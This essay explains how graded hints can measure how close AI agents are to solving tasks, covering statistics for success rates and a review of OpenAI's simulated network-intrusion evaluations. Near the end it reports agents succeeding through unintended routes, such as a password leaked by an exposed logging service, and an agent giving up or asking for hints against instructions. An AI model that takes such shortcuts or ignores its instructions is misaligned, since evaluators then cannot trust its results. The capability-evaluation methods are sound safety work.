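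If a misleading hint lowers the success rate, the agent is responding to hints, so a real hint that fails probably gave too little information. If neither hint changes the rate, the agent may be ignoring both. But hint ladders are mostly used on tasks that agents fail, and a success rate that is already zero can't fall. When it is zero, the evaluator has to look at what the agent does after the hint, such as whether it starts listing the ways to cover the corners.

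A language model can do this reading, but its answers depend on the question it is asked. Liu and colleagues had the model JEV score every action in 462 complete household runs from 0 to 1. Actions that completed a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when they asked whether the task would succeed after the action, but 0.36 higher when they asked whether the action had helped to achieve the goal. To find out whether an agent used a hint, an evaluator should likewise ask about particular actions after the hint, because a question about the whole run mostly produces a judgement of the outcome.

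### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the part of a hint that gives away more than its rung should. The most developed tools for measuring it come from research on quiz questions. *HINTEVAL* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that scores hints for factual questions with short answers. Its answer leakage score estimates how much a hint reveals the answer, and its convergence score how well the hint narrows down the possible answers. Three other scores cover relevance, readability and familiarity, meaning how well known the information in the hint is. The toolkit offers several ways to calculate the scores, from simple statistics to neural networks and large language models.

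One of their examples asks which musician's album "Bad" produced five consecutive number one singles. The answer is Michael Jackson.

| Hint | Convergence | Familiarity | Answer leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is called the "King of Pop" | 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| He has 39 Guinness World Records | 0.64 | 1 | 0.53 |
| The names of his first and second wives | 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The nickname would give almost anyone the answer, yet it has a lower leakage score than the vague hint about records. Its score is the same as that of the wives' names, which far fewer people would recognise. A low leakage score therefore doesn't mean that the reader still has work to do. Convergence and familiarity together better indicate how much work is left, since a hint that leaves one possible answer and uses well-known facts is nearly the answer itself.

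Across two collections of hints, convergence and leakage tended to rise together. This is expected because a hint that rules out more wrong answers comes closer to revealing the right one. Convergence must increase with each rung of a hint ladder, so the evaluator can't just minimise leakage and instead has to keep it within the limit for each rung.

Mozafari and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. They had a language model write 2,500 hints, removed those with leakage scores above 0.8, and had 20 people rate the remaining 2,214. The rank correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings was 0.61 for convergence and 0.53 for leakage, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order. Removing the worst leaks may have lowered the leakage correlation, because the remaining hints varied less in leakage. Even so, scores like these are good enough for flagging suspicious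 hints for a person to read, but not for approving a ladder without human review.

In another comparison, hints from models that knew the answer generally leaked less and narrowed the possibilities better than hints from models that saw only the question, although the difference was smaller for stronger models. Presumably, a writer who knows the answer can avoid giving it away. This is a reason to write a hint ladder from a full solution, as long as someone else checks the hints.

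For agent tasks, these measures are unsuitable because they compare the hint with the final answer. The answer to the chessboard puzzle is that no covering exists. The hint "Count the squares of each colour" doesn't mention this, so the comparison would show little leakage even though the hint reveals the crux. An agent's final product may also be a long program or proof, and a hint can share many words with it without helping. The evaluator should therefore compare each hint with the one-sentence statement of the crux and with the text of the higher rungs.

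For convergence, the evaluator can list the approaches that unaided agents try, rather than possible answers. These might include spirals, smaller boards, matching algorithms, counting by rows and counting by colour. A reader then marks which approaches still look promising after each hint. If the first hint cuts the list from eight approaches to one, it gives away too much.

One way to check whether a hint reveals too much is to show it to someone who has not seen the task and ask them for the solution. Suppose a hint is meant to tell a coding agent only where a fault lies, but it reads "The date parser swaps day and month, so reverse the first two fields." Someone who has never seen the program could write the repair from that sentence, so the hint reveals too much. "The fault is in the date parser" passes the check because it gives only the location.

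The check can give false alarms, because a language model that reads about dominoes and coloured squares will probably recognise the famous puzzle and recite the proof. To find out whether the knowledge came from the hint, the evaluator can show the task without the hint to another copy of the model. If that copy also states the crux, the task is too familiar, and rewording the hint won't help.

A hint that passes this check can still give away too much. "The fault is in the file you opened last" means nothing to an outsider, but the agent can learn from it exactly where to look. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check with a reader who has the task and the agent's notes up to that point, but no tools. If the reader can state the crux from a hint that should only point towards it, the hint needs rewriting.

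## Turning success at each hint level into an estimate of distance

Different ways of summarising the same hint-ladder results can place an agent near the crux or far from it. The invented results below come from 150 separate runs, 30 at each of five rungs, from rung 0 at the bottom to rung 4 at the top.

| Rung | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate | 95% interval | Gain over the rung below, in points | 95% interval for the gain |
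|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 11% | | |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 11% | 0 | −11 to 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 3 to 26% | 10 | −3 to 26 |
| 3 | 14 | 47% | 30 to 64% | 37 | 14 to 55 |
| 4 | 24 | 80% | 63 to 90% | 33 | 9 to 53 |

The textbook interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / runs). With 0 successes in 30 runs, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that textbook intervals missed the true rate too often. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the table uses. A Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / runs) of the observed rate. The interval for each gain combines the Wilson limits of the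 two rungs it compares.

Sometimes only the upper limit on the success rate matters. An agent with a success rate of p fails 30 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^30. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent, so 30 failures rule out higher rates at the 95 per cent level. The table shows 11 per cent because its intervals split the 5 per cent risk of error between their two ends.

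### The lowest sufficient rung and the gain per rung

The simplest measure of distance is the lowest rung at which the success rate reaches a stated level. If the level is 50 per cent, this agent needs rung 4, but it missed that level at rung 3 by only one success. If its true success rate at rung 3 is 47 per cent, a repeat of the 30 runs would reach 50 per cent more than 40 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would then report rung 3. The evaluator should therefore report the distance as "rung 3 or 4".

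The estimate also depends on the required success rate. The agent needs rung 2 to succeed 10 per cent of the time, and no rung is enough for it to reach 90 per cent. A company relying on the agent might care about 90 per cent, whereas an attacker who can easily try again may be content with 10 per cent or much less. The evaluator should choose the required rate before seeing the results.

At rung 4, where the agent has the crux, it still fails in a fifth of its runs. Dividing the success rate at each rung by 80 per cent therefore gives a rough estimate that the agent reached the crux in 12.5 per cent of runs at rung 2 and 58 per cent at rung 3. So the agent probably needs rung 3 to reach the crux in at least half of its runs, but rung 4 to complete the task in at least half of them.

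Some evaluators may want a finer estimate than a whole rung. A straight line between success rates of 47 per cent at rung 3 and 80 per cent at rung 4 crosses 50 per cent at about rung 3.1. The decimal means only "just above rung 3", because the steps between rungs are not equal.

The gain per rung shows which piece of information helped. In the example, rungs 3 and 4 account for nearly all the improvement, but it is unclear which helped more because the intervals for their gains overlap almost completely. The gains also depend on how the evaluator divided the crux into rungs.

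### Bits of help

Measuring improvement in percentage points can understate it. A rise in the success rate from 1 to 11 per cent and a rise from 80 to 90 per cent are both 10 points, but the first cuts the average number of attempts per success from 100 to about 9, while the second hardly changes it. Measuring help in bits captures this difference.

A hint carries one bit of information if it halves the number of equally likely approaches to a problem. If exactly one of 32 equally likely approaches is right and a hint narrows them to 4, the hint carries log₂(32/4) = 3 bits. For an agent that picks an approach at random on each try, the hint cuts the average number of tries from 32 to 4, a factor of eight. For an agent that never repeats an approach, it cuts the average from 16.5 to 2.5, a factor of about 6.6.

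Extra tries can replace a hint only if someone can check each try. A user with a proof checker can throw away 31 wrong attempts and keep the right one, which isn't possible for a user who has to act on the first answer.

Real agents favour some approaches over others, so the same hint can give different agents different amounts of information. The word "colours" gives 1 bit to an agent that considers colours in half of its attempts at the chessboard, and about 10 bits to one that does so once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator can estimate the number of bits by dividing the success rate with the hint by the rate without it and taking log₂ of the result.

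In the example, going from rung 2 to rung 3 multiplies the success rate by 4.7, a gain of 2.2 bits. Going from rung 3 to rung 4 multiplies it by 1.7, a gain of 0.8 bits. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the first is nearly three times as large in bits. Percentage points are the better measure for a user who gets one attempt, while bits are better for a user who can make many attempts and check them.

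The value of the whole ladder is harder to estimate, because the agent failed all thirty tries at rung 0, and comparing success rates would mean dividing by zero. If the unaided success rate is at most 9.5 per cent, the top rung is worth at least log₂(80/9.5), or 3.1 bits. The thirty failures are also consistent with a value of 20 bits, in which case the agent would need about a million times as many tries without the top rung.

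### From hinted success to unaided success

To succeed unaided, an agent has to find the crux and then finish the task. If f is the chance that it finds the crux and g is the chance that it finishes once it knows the crux, then

unaided success rate = f × g.

The success rate at the top rung is an estimate of g, so dividing the unaided rate by g gives f. In the example, the unaided rate is at most 9.5 per cent and g is about 80 per cent, so f, the share of attempts in which the agent finds the crux by itself, is at most about 12 per cent (0.095/0.80).

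But the 80 per cent comes from only 30 runs, and if the true figure is lower, the bound on f should be higher. A cautious evaluator can allow a 2.5 per cent risk of error for each of the two rates, so that both limits hold at least 95 per cent of the time. The upper limit on the unaided rate is then 1 − 0.025^(1/30), or 11.6 per cent. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) binomial method gives a lower limit of 61.4 per cent for g. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one puts f at no more than 19 per cent.

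That figure assumes bad luck in both sets of runs at once. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors, which treat all values of each rate as equally likely beforehand, combines the two uncertainties and again gives about 12 per cent. Both answers are defensible, so the evaluator should say which method they used.

The evaluator can tighten the bound by adding runs at rung 0. Another 60 unaided failures would cut the 12 per cent to about 4 per cent, while more runs at the top rung would at best confirm the 80 per cent.

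The method breaks down when g is small. If the agent had succeeded in only 3 of 30 runs at the top rung, the same division would give 0.095/0.10, or 95 per cent, which is too high to be a useful limit. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a similar case. Agents had to improve on published AI research, and in some runs they received a short description of a successful method's core idea, without code or settings. The hinted agents still did poorly. On a task about replay buffers, which store past experience for a learning program, the hinted agent averaged 71, compared with 4,101 for the best published method. The researchers conclude that execution held the agents back more than a lack of ideas.

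### When being told differs from finding out

The formula requires the agent's chance of finishing after it finds the key insight by itself, but the top hint level measures its chance of finishing after someone tells it the insight. Either chance could be higher.

An agent given the top-rung hint has the crux for all 300 steps, but an unaided agent might not find it until step 250, which leaves less time to use it. If it then finishes only 40 per cent of the time, the bound on f rises from 12 to 24 per cent. To check for this, the evaluator can give the top-rung hint late, from saved states and with the usual controls for late hints, and use the lower success rate in the formula.

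An agent might also finish more often when it finds the crux itself than when it is told, because it has worked out why the idea matters. In guidance tests by Li and Goyal, models rarely solved hard mathematics questions even when given the start of a correct solution, which suggests that models can struggle to use ideas that are not their own. Qwen3-1.7B had learned from the outputs of the much larger Qwen3-235B, yet guidance from that model helped it no more than guidance from others. If agents do finish less often when told the crux, the measured 80 per cent is too low and the true bound on f is below 12 per cent, so the 12 per cent figure is cautious.

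An evaluator can test the assumption on a similar but easier task, where the agent sometimes finds the crux unaided. The evaluator reads the unaided attempts to identify those in which the agent found the crux, then compares their success rate with the agent's success rate when it is told the crux.

If the agent sometimes succeeds without the crux, as a solver with Winograd's proof would, the unaided success rate is higher than f × g. Dividing that rate by g then overstates f, so an upper bound on f calculated this way is still valid.

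Averaging over tasks before dividing can give a wrong answer. Suppose an agent finds the crux of one task in 20 per cent of attempts but can never finish that task. It never finds the crux of a second task, but would always finish it if given the crux. On average, f is 10 per cent and g is 50 per cent, which suggests an unaided success rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate is zero on both tasks. The evaluator should do the calculation for each task separately.

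### The first hint that worked

Trying each hint level once, from weakest to strongest, and reporting the first one that works makes agents look closer to the insight than they are, because every extra level is another chance to succeed by luck. Suppose there are ten levels and the hints are useless, so that the agent succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts at every level. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. In about two tests out of three, the evaluator would report that a hint had helped the agent solve the task.

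The result also varies from test to test. If the rates in the example table are the agent's true rates, an agent given one attempt per rung would first succeed at rung 2 in 10 per cent of tests, at rung 3 in 42 per cent and at rung 4 in 38 per cent. It would never succeed in the remaining 10 per cent.

Making more attempts per rung doesn't help if a single success is still enough to pass the rung. An agent with a 1 per cent success rate at some rung has a 26 per cent chance of at least one success in 30 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. An evaluator with a larger budget would therefore report a shorter distance for the same agent, and one who gives some rungs more attempts than others would raise the chance of recording a success at those rungs.

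Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, used a rule of this kind to shorten the reasoning of language models. They split one model's long reasoning into episodes at phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". They then gave the first k episodes as a hint to a related model that normally answers without long reasoning. They defined the minimum effective hint as the smallest k for which this second model answers correctly. If no hint worked, they counted the problem as needing the complete reasoning.

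Of 1,003 problems, the second model solved 357 without a hint and 264 with part of the reasoning. The other 382 counted as needing all of it. Fan and colleagues then trained the reasoning models to write only as much reasoning as each problem seemed to need, which cut the length by 31.5 per cent on average with little change in accuracy.

The published procedure tries each hint length once and stops at the first right answer. It also ends the search early, because most successful hints were no longer than 25 episodes. If a model had the same 10 per cent chance of answering correctly at every length from 0 to 25, this search would still find a "minimum effective hint" on 94 per cent of problems. Some errors of this sort are tolerable in training data, but the minimum hint length would be misleading as a measure of distance.

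On competition mathematics, after first succeeding with a hint, the model kept solving only 25 to 32 per cent of the problems at every longer hint. On the rest, it failed with at least one longer hint. Fan and colleagues think that a few pivotal episodes provide most of the help and that later ones can distract the model.

That may be right, but chance could produce much the same figure. Suppose longer hints do no harm, and the model succeeds 95 per cent of the time at every hint length beyond the one where it first succeeds. With one attempt at each of 25 longer hints, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of succeeding on all of them. To show that a longer hint lowers the success rate, an evaluator needs repeated attempts at both lengths.

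*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the more directly the training hints revealed the answer, the worse the model did afterwards. This is not further evidence of reversals, because it concerns what a model learns from practice with hints, not whether a stronger hint lowers success in the attempt that includes it.

### Fitting a curve that never falls

Small reversals are common even when no hint does harm. If an agent's true success rate is 50 per cent at two neighbouring rungs, it will do worse at the higher one in about 45 per cent of tests with 30 runs per rung. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test increasing doses of a drug on a few patients. They often use isotonic regression, which finds the set of rates that is closest to the observed rates and never falls as the dose rises.

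*Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The procedure goes through the doses from lowest to highest, and wherever a rate is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients. If the next rate is lower than this average, it is included in the average too. Rates already in order stay the same, so the procedure would not change the example table. If an agent had 5 successes in 30 runs at one rung and 4 in 30 at the next, both rates would become 15 per cent, which is a sensible correction.

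Like a staircase, the procedure assumes without testing that stronger hints never reduce success. In the staircase example, the agent misled by the second hint might succeed in 18 of 30 runs at rung 1, 3 of 30 at rung 2 and 27 of 30 at rung 3. Pooling the first two rungs gives 21 successes in 60 runs, or 35 per cent for each. The fitted curve then reaches 50 per cent only above rung 2, although the agent already succeeds 60 per cent of the time at rung 1. If the true rates at the first two rungs were equal, a fall as large as the one from 18 to 3 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests, so this reversal is almost certainly real. The evaluator should always publish the unfitted counts and, before pooling a large reversal, run more attempts and read what the agent did with the hint.

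Pooling rungs also leaves a flat stretch in the curve, and if that stretch lies exactly at the stated level, several rungs fit the definition. Oron and Flournoy's improvement replaces each flat stretch with a single point at the average dose, so the curve keeps rising. Averaging makes sense for doses in milligrams, but an "average rung" has no clear meaning.

In the example, the agent failed all 30 runs at rung 0 and all 30 at rung 1. If the first hint can't hurt, as assumed, the unaided success rate is no higher than the rate at rung 1, so all 60 failures count as evidence about it. The upper bound on unaided success then falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, and the upper bound on finding the crux falls from 12 to 6 per cent. But if the first hint sent the agent in the wrong direction, the 30 failures at rung 1 are not evidence about unaided success, and the tighter bounds are unjustified.

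### Milestones

Evaluators had tried to estimate rare success from assisted attempts before they had hint ladders of this kind. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for tests of dangerous capabilities. The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent has to complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step, with the earlier ones already done, and multiplies the success rates:

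chance of completing the task = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 after step 1 × … × chance of the last step after all the others.

The formula f × g is the same calculation with two steps, finding the crux and finishing.

The method needs fewer runs because it tests late steps as often as early ones. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent succeeds at each 10 per cent of the time, so it completes the task in 1 per cent of attempts. In 100 complete attempts, about ten would reach the second step, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none would succeed. Running each step 100 times instead reduces the variance of the estimated completion rate to about a fifth.

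*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with the actual success rates on ten tasks. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics questions, and each step depended on the one before. GPT-4o attempted most of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the easier ones. The researchers ran 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone.

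When an attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right result for every milestone in order, the actual success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, as is usual in practice, the actual rates were higher and fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, because agents reached right answers without passing through the milestones as planned. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose sequential tasks, which suit the method, so the underestimate is probably larger on open-ended ones. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating an agent is worse than overestimating it.

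In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examined what a milestone test implies about many attempts. Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

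Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same 40 failures to calculate how many tries at single milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, because it then needs to pass each milestone only once and doesn't need four successes in a row.

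The same holds for a crux. Suppose an agent finds the crux in 10 per cent of attempts and, once it has found it, finishes 10 per cent of the time. If the agent starts afresh each time, it has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If it writes the crux in its notes and reads them before the next attempt, the chance is 64 per cent. An evaluator who estimates f and g from separate runs should therefore say whether the agent will have a memory in real use.

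These calculations depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that success rates measured from prepared starting points also set a limit on the agent's success when it reaches those points by itself. A milestone test doesn't check this, just as the top rung of a hint ladder doesn't check whether being told the insight is equivalent to finding it. The assumption fails if the attempts share a hidden cause of success, such as a software version that makes every step easy.

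Multilevel splitting is a statistical method that avoids prepared starting points. It makes many attempts, copies those that got furthest and continues from there, so every later stage starts from a state the system reached itself. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this method to the internal activity of language models. Under roughly symmetric penalties for error, the adapted method beat the best competing method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. These models are tiny, and estimating a rare output is much simpler than estimating success on a long agent task.

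### Expert choices and the right weight for help

Phuong and colleagues' other proposed method, expert best-of-N, measures help in bits. At every step, the model writes N possible continuations, and a program sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first continuation, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success, so picking number i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

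An agent that needs the first, first and third continuations on a three-step task thus gets an estimate of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48. But an agent that needs no help on ten easy steps gets 1 in 1,024, even if it would complete them every time, because the method adds one bit each time it accepts the model's first choice. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on all ten tasks, and that its estimates had little relation to the actual rates. Bits calculated from success rates on a hint ladder don't include this extra bit, because a hint that doesn't change the success rate counts as zero bits.

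Højmark and colleagues suggest taking the correction from importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. It makes the rare event more common, then compensates by weighting each occurrence by its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this to rare failures of language models. The estimate becomes unreliable if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that matters in the original model.

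Hints also make success more common. If the evaluator can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, they can use successful hinted attempts to estimate the unaided success rate. They weight each success by the probability of the same attempt without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. The probabilities of the command results cancel out of this ratio, since the environment responds in the same way to the same actions.

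Suppose that each of the 14 successful attempts at rung 3 in the example would be 64 times less likely without the hint. The estimated unaided success rate is then (14/30)/64, or 0.7 per cent, even though the agent never succeeded unaided. If this factor varies between attempts, the estimate can depend mostly on a single attempt. For example, if 13 of the successes would be 1,000 times less likely without the hint and the other only 4 times less likely, the estimate is 0.9 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from that other attempt.

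Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related lower bound. For each successful hinted attempt, they take the logarithm of its probability with the hint minus the logarithm without it. They call the average of these differences the hint reliance, and prove that

hint reliance = log(hinted success rate / unaided success rate) + D,

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the successful attempts with the hint differ from those without it. Since D is never negative, the unaided success rate is at least the hinted rate × exp(−hint reliance). With logarithms to base 2, the first term is exactly the number of bits that the hint is worth on the hint ladder.

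When every success would be 64 times less likely without the hint, the reliance is 6 bits and the lower bound is 0.7 per cent, the same as the estimate above. In the uneven case, the reliance averages 9.4 bits and the bound is 0.07 per cent. One lucky attempt changes the bound less than it changes the estimate, but the bound still depends on which successes happened to occur.

Xia and colleagues use the measure to distinguish between hints that may raise success equally. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step that the model could have taken by itself. Telling the model that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) gives it the result of that step, so its successful attempts should depend more on the hint.

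For long agent tasks, the bound is often too low to be useful. Small differences in probability add up over thousands of words, and an attempt that mentions "the hint" is extremely unlikely without a hint. Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the length of the attempt. This works for choosing training hints, but the result is no longer a valid lower bound on unaided success. The evaluator can reduce the problem by wording hints so that the agent has no reason to mention them, and by using the bound only for tasks that take a few steps.

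## Hint levels in published tests of AI agents

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced three levels of hints in its tests of whether its models could break into simulated computer networks. Over the next ten months, it gave later models the same two tasks. The results can therefore help show whether, after one model succeeds with a hint, a later model soon succeeds without one.

### A plan and partial code

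OpenAI described the test in its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' abilities and risks. In the larger scenario, Online Retailer, the agent starts with access to one machine in the network of a small online shop. It has to explore the network, find login details for the shop's web server, get that server to run the agent's commands, and from there reach confidential data in cloud storage. The smaller scenario, Simple Privilege Escalation, has only two machines, and the agent has to reach the second and gain full control of it.

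OpenAI tested the agent in both scenarios under three conditions. In the first, the agent got only the goal and a login key for its starting machine. In the second, OpenAI added a rough plan, and in the third, it provided part of the attack code. OpenAI ran 30 attempts per condition in Online Retailer and 16 in the smaller scenario.

No model solved either scenario unaided or with the plan. With partial code, o3 and o4-mini solved both, and they solved the smaller one most of the time. The older models GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini struggled with Online Retailer even with partial code, and didn't always read the code properly. Their failures with less help are therefore weak evidence about what they could have worked out, which is why an evaluator needs a top rung as a control.

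OpenAI also recorded which intermediate steps the agents reached. The agents did not get far on Online Retailer without help. o3 and o4-mini made much more progress with the plan, which identified the relevant systems and the rough order in which to tackle them. But they got stuck trying to find a way to run their own commands on the web server. They got past this step with the partial code.

That step was the crux, and the gap between hint levels was wide there. The plan mostly helped with the work before it, while the code supplied much of the solution. An evaluator could have added one hint that named the kind of weakness in the web server and another that gave its location. Without such hints, it is unclear whether the models failed to find the weakness or found it and couldn't exploit it. Success with the code doesn't settle this, because it shows only that a model can use code someone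 else wrote.

In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone unaided but failed to carry out the final exploit, so it scored zero despite this progress. However, an agent can reach the last step and get stuck there, like the solver with 30 dominoes on the chessboard.

The milestones were also imperfect. OpenAI left out some necessary steps because it could not detect them reliably. When OpenAI repeated the test in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, the agent found the web server's username more often than other models did. OpenAI thought the agent had probably guessed it by trying many names, without completing the step that was supposed to reveal it.

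### One attempt or twelve

OpenAI scored attempts without help and attempts with the plan using pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. It scored attempts with the partial code using pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

An agent that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts without the code has a pass@12 of 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent. If the same agent succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts with the code, that rate would equal its pass@12 without the code, even though the code made each attempt about nine times as likely to succeed.

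In April the difference in measures didn't change the order of the conditions, because the agents failed every attempt in the first two and so scored zero on either measure. The problem became more serious in August with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which still used pass@12 for unaided attempts but now used pass@1 for attempts with the plan. An agent with success rates of 5 per cent unaided and 30 per cent with the plan would score 46 and 30 per cent, so the plan would appear to have made it worse.

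An agent's true pass@12, its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, can also be well above zero when the measured value is zero. If an agent fails all 30 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would give a pass@12 of 70 per cent. If it fails all 16 attempts, the upper limits are 17 per cent for the success rate and 89 per cent for pass@12.

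In July, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unaided attempts at Simple Privilege Escalation. For the August card, OpenAI made 30 attempts, and it attributed the one success to the larger number of attempts. That explanation is plausible, because an agent with a one-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row 58 per cent of the time. The usual estimate of pass@12 from one success in 30 attempts is 40 per cent, the chance that a random 12 of the 30 include the successful one. The same agent's estimated pass@12 would therefore have risen from 0 to 40 per cent in a month.

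### Whether the ladder gave warning

For each of the two original scenarios, the table shows the least help any model had solved it with by the time of each card. OpenAI published the November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks.

| System card | Simple Privilege Escalation | Online Retailer | Conditions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, o3 and o4-mini | Partial code | Partial code | No help, plan, partial code |
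| July 2025, ChatGPT agent | Partial code | Partial code | No help, plan, partial code |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | No help | Plan | No help, plan |
| November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No help | No help | No help |

On Online Retailer, the hint levels showed progress before any model succeeded unaided. Models needed partial code in April, one succeeded with the plan in August, and another needed no help in November. On Simple Privilege Escalation, models went from needing the code in July to occasionally succeeding unaided in August, with no intermediate stage. Part of that change came from running more attempts.

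The August card allows a slightly broader check because OpenAI had added three scenarios, bringing the total to five. It had also dropped the partial code, which made the task too easy. It made 30 attempts at each scenario in both remaining conditions, unaided and with the plan. The most successful model was gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller member of the GPT-5 family. Unaided, it solved only Simple Privilege Escalation, twice. With the plan, it solved that scenario consistently and two of the new ones a few times, and it became the first model to solve Online Retailer. OpenAI mentioned no success on the remaining scenario, even with the plan.

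In August, four scenarios were still unsolved without help, and the plan was enough for three of them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later solved all four unaided. OpenAI reported three of these results in November and the fourth in December, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). In this small sample, success with the plan was a good sign that unaided success was near, but the one scenario for which the plan was not enough was also solved unaided by December.

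The improvement may have come mainly from longer work rather than better ideas. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max continue through up to ten context windows, condensing the contents of its working memory each time it filled up. OpenAI named this ability to handle long tasks as one of the main reasons for the model's progress in cybersecurity. In August, the larger gpt-5-thinking had done worse than gpt-5-thinking-mini, probably because it typically stopped sooner. A plan saves an agent much of the exploration, so an agent that can explore for longer needs a plan less. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to let the August models continue through as many context windows.

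In August, OpenAI cited how much help gpt-5-thinking-mini needed as one reason its results did not amount to a significant cyber risk. That reason applied to an agent working alone on Online Retailer for about three months, but it never applied to a user who already had a rough plan and could type it in.

### After the hint levels disappeared

From November, OpenAI reported only whether a model passed each scenario, meaning it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts would pass 56 per cent of the time, so two models with that success rate would get different results about half the time.

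This makes some of the later comparisons hard to interpret. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex both failed two scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed. The newer models may have been worse at those scenarios or just unlucky. Success rates at two or three hint levels would have helped to distinguish these explanations, since a model that nearly always succeeds after a small hint is closer to solving a scenario than one that fails even with a detailed plan.

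CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications, has one version with a general task description and another that also describes the weakness. OpenAI used only the first, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of the hint. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on that version, which meant a hint could raise the score by at most 10 percentage points.

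OpenAI used hints again for one new scenario in the February card. The agent had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and then attack the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses the attack required, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them.

This hint was more informative than the rough plans because it replaced one identifiable piece of work. Earlier models could use the addresses but could not obtain them, so the crux was analysing the program. The case also shows a limit of measuring help in bits. A memory address is very hard to guess, so the hint counts as a lot of help by that measure, and many more random guesses would not have replaced it. But a model that can analyse the program can work out the address. GPT-5.2-Codex, which had failed the scenario without help,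 was only about two months older than the model that solved it.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its risk framework. Solving these scenarios unaided differs from attacking a well-defended organisation, because simulated networks contain fewer distractions than real ones and most of these had no active defence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find weaknesses and parts of attacks but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

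### Success without the crux

An unaided success can mislead an evaluator who wants to know about one particular insight, as OpenAI's later scenario Leaked Token shows. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve it, but it used a route that OpenAI had not intended, so its success did not show whether it could find the intended crux. After OpenAI closed that route, GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario, although it did better overall.

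In the other scenario, HTTPS Oracle, the agent was supposed to discover a fault in a web server's encryption. GPT-5.3-Codex instead found the password it needed in data from a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed. After OpenAI fixed this mistake, the model found the encryption fault. So it had already been able to find the fault when it used the easier method.

The first attempts looked alike in both cases, and the difference appeared only in the repeat runs. Evaluators who want to measure how close an agent came to a key insight should therefore close each unintended route and test again. If they are measuring danger, they should also keep the original result, because a real attacker can use any route that works.

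The February card also describes a small form of help. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its own challenges, found that the agent sometimes stopped before solving one, often by giving up or asking for hints despite instructions not to. Irregular then restarted the session and made the agent continue, which prevented some early failures without giving it any information about the solution. In a hint test, attempts at rung 0 also need to be restarted when the agent stops early.

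### Web applications and internal networks

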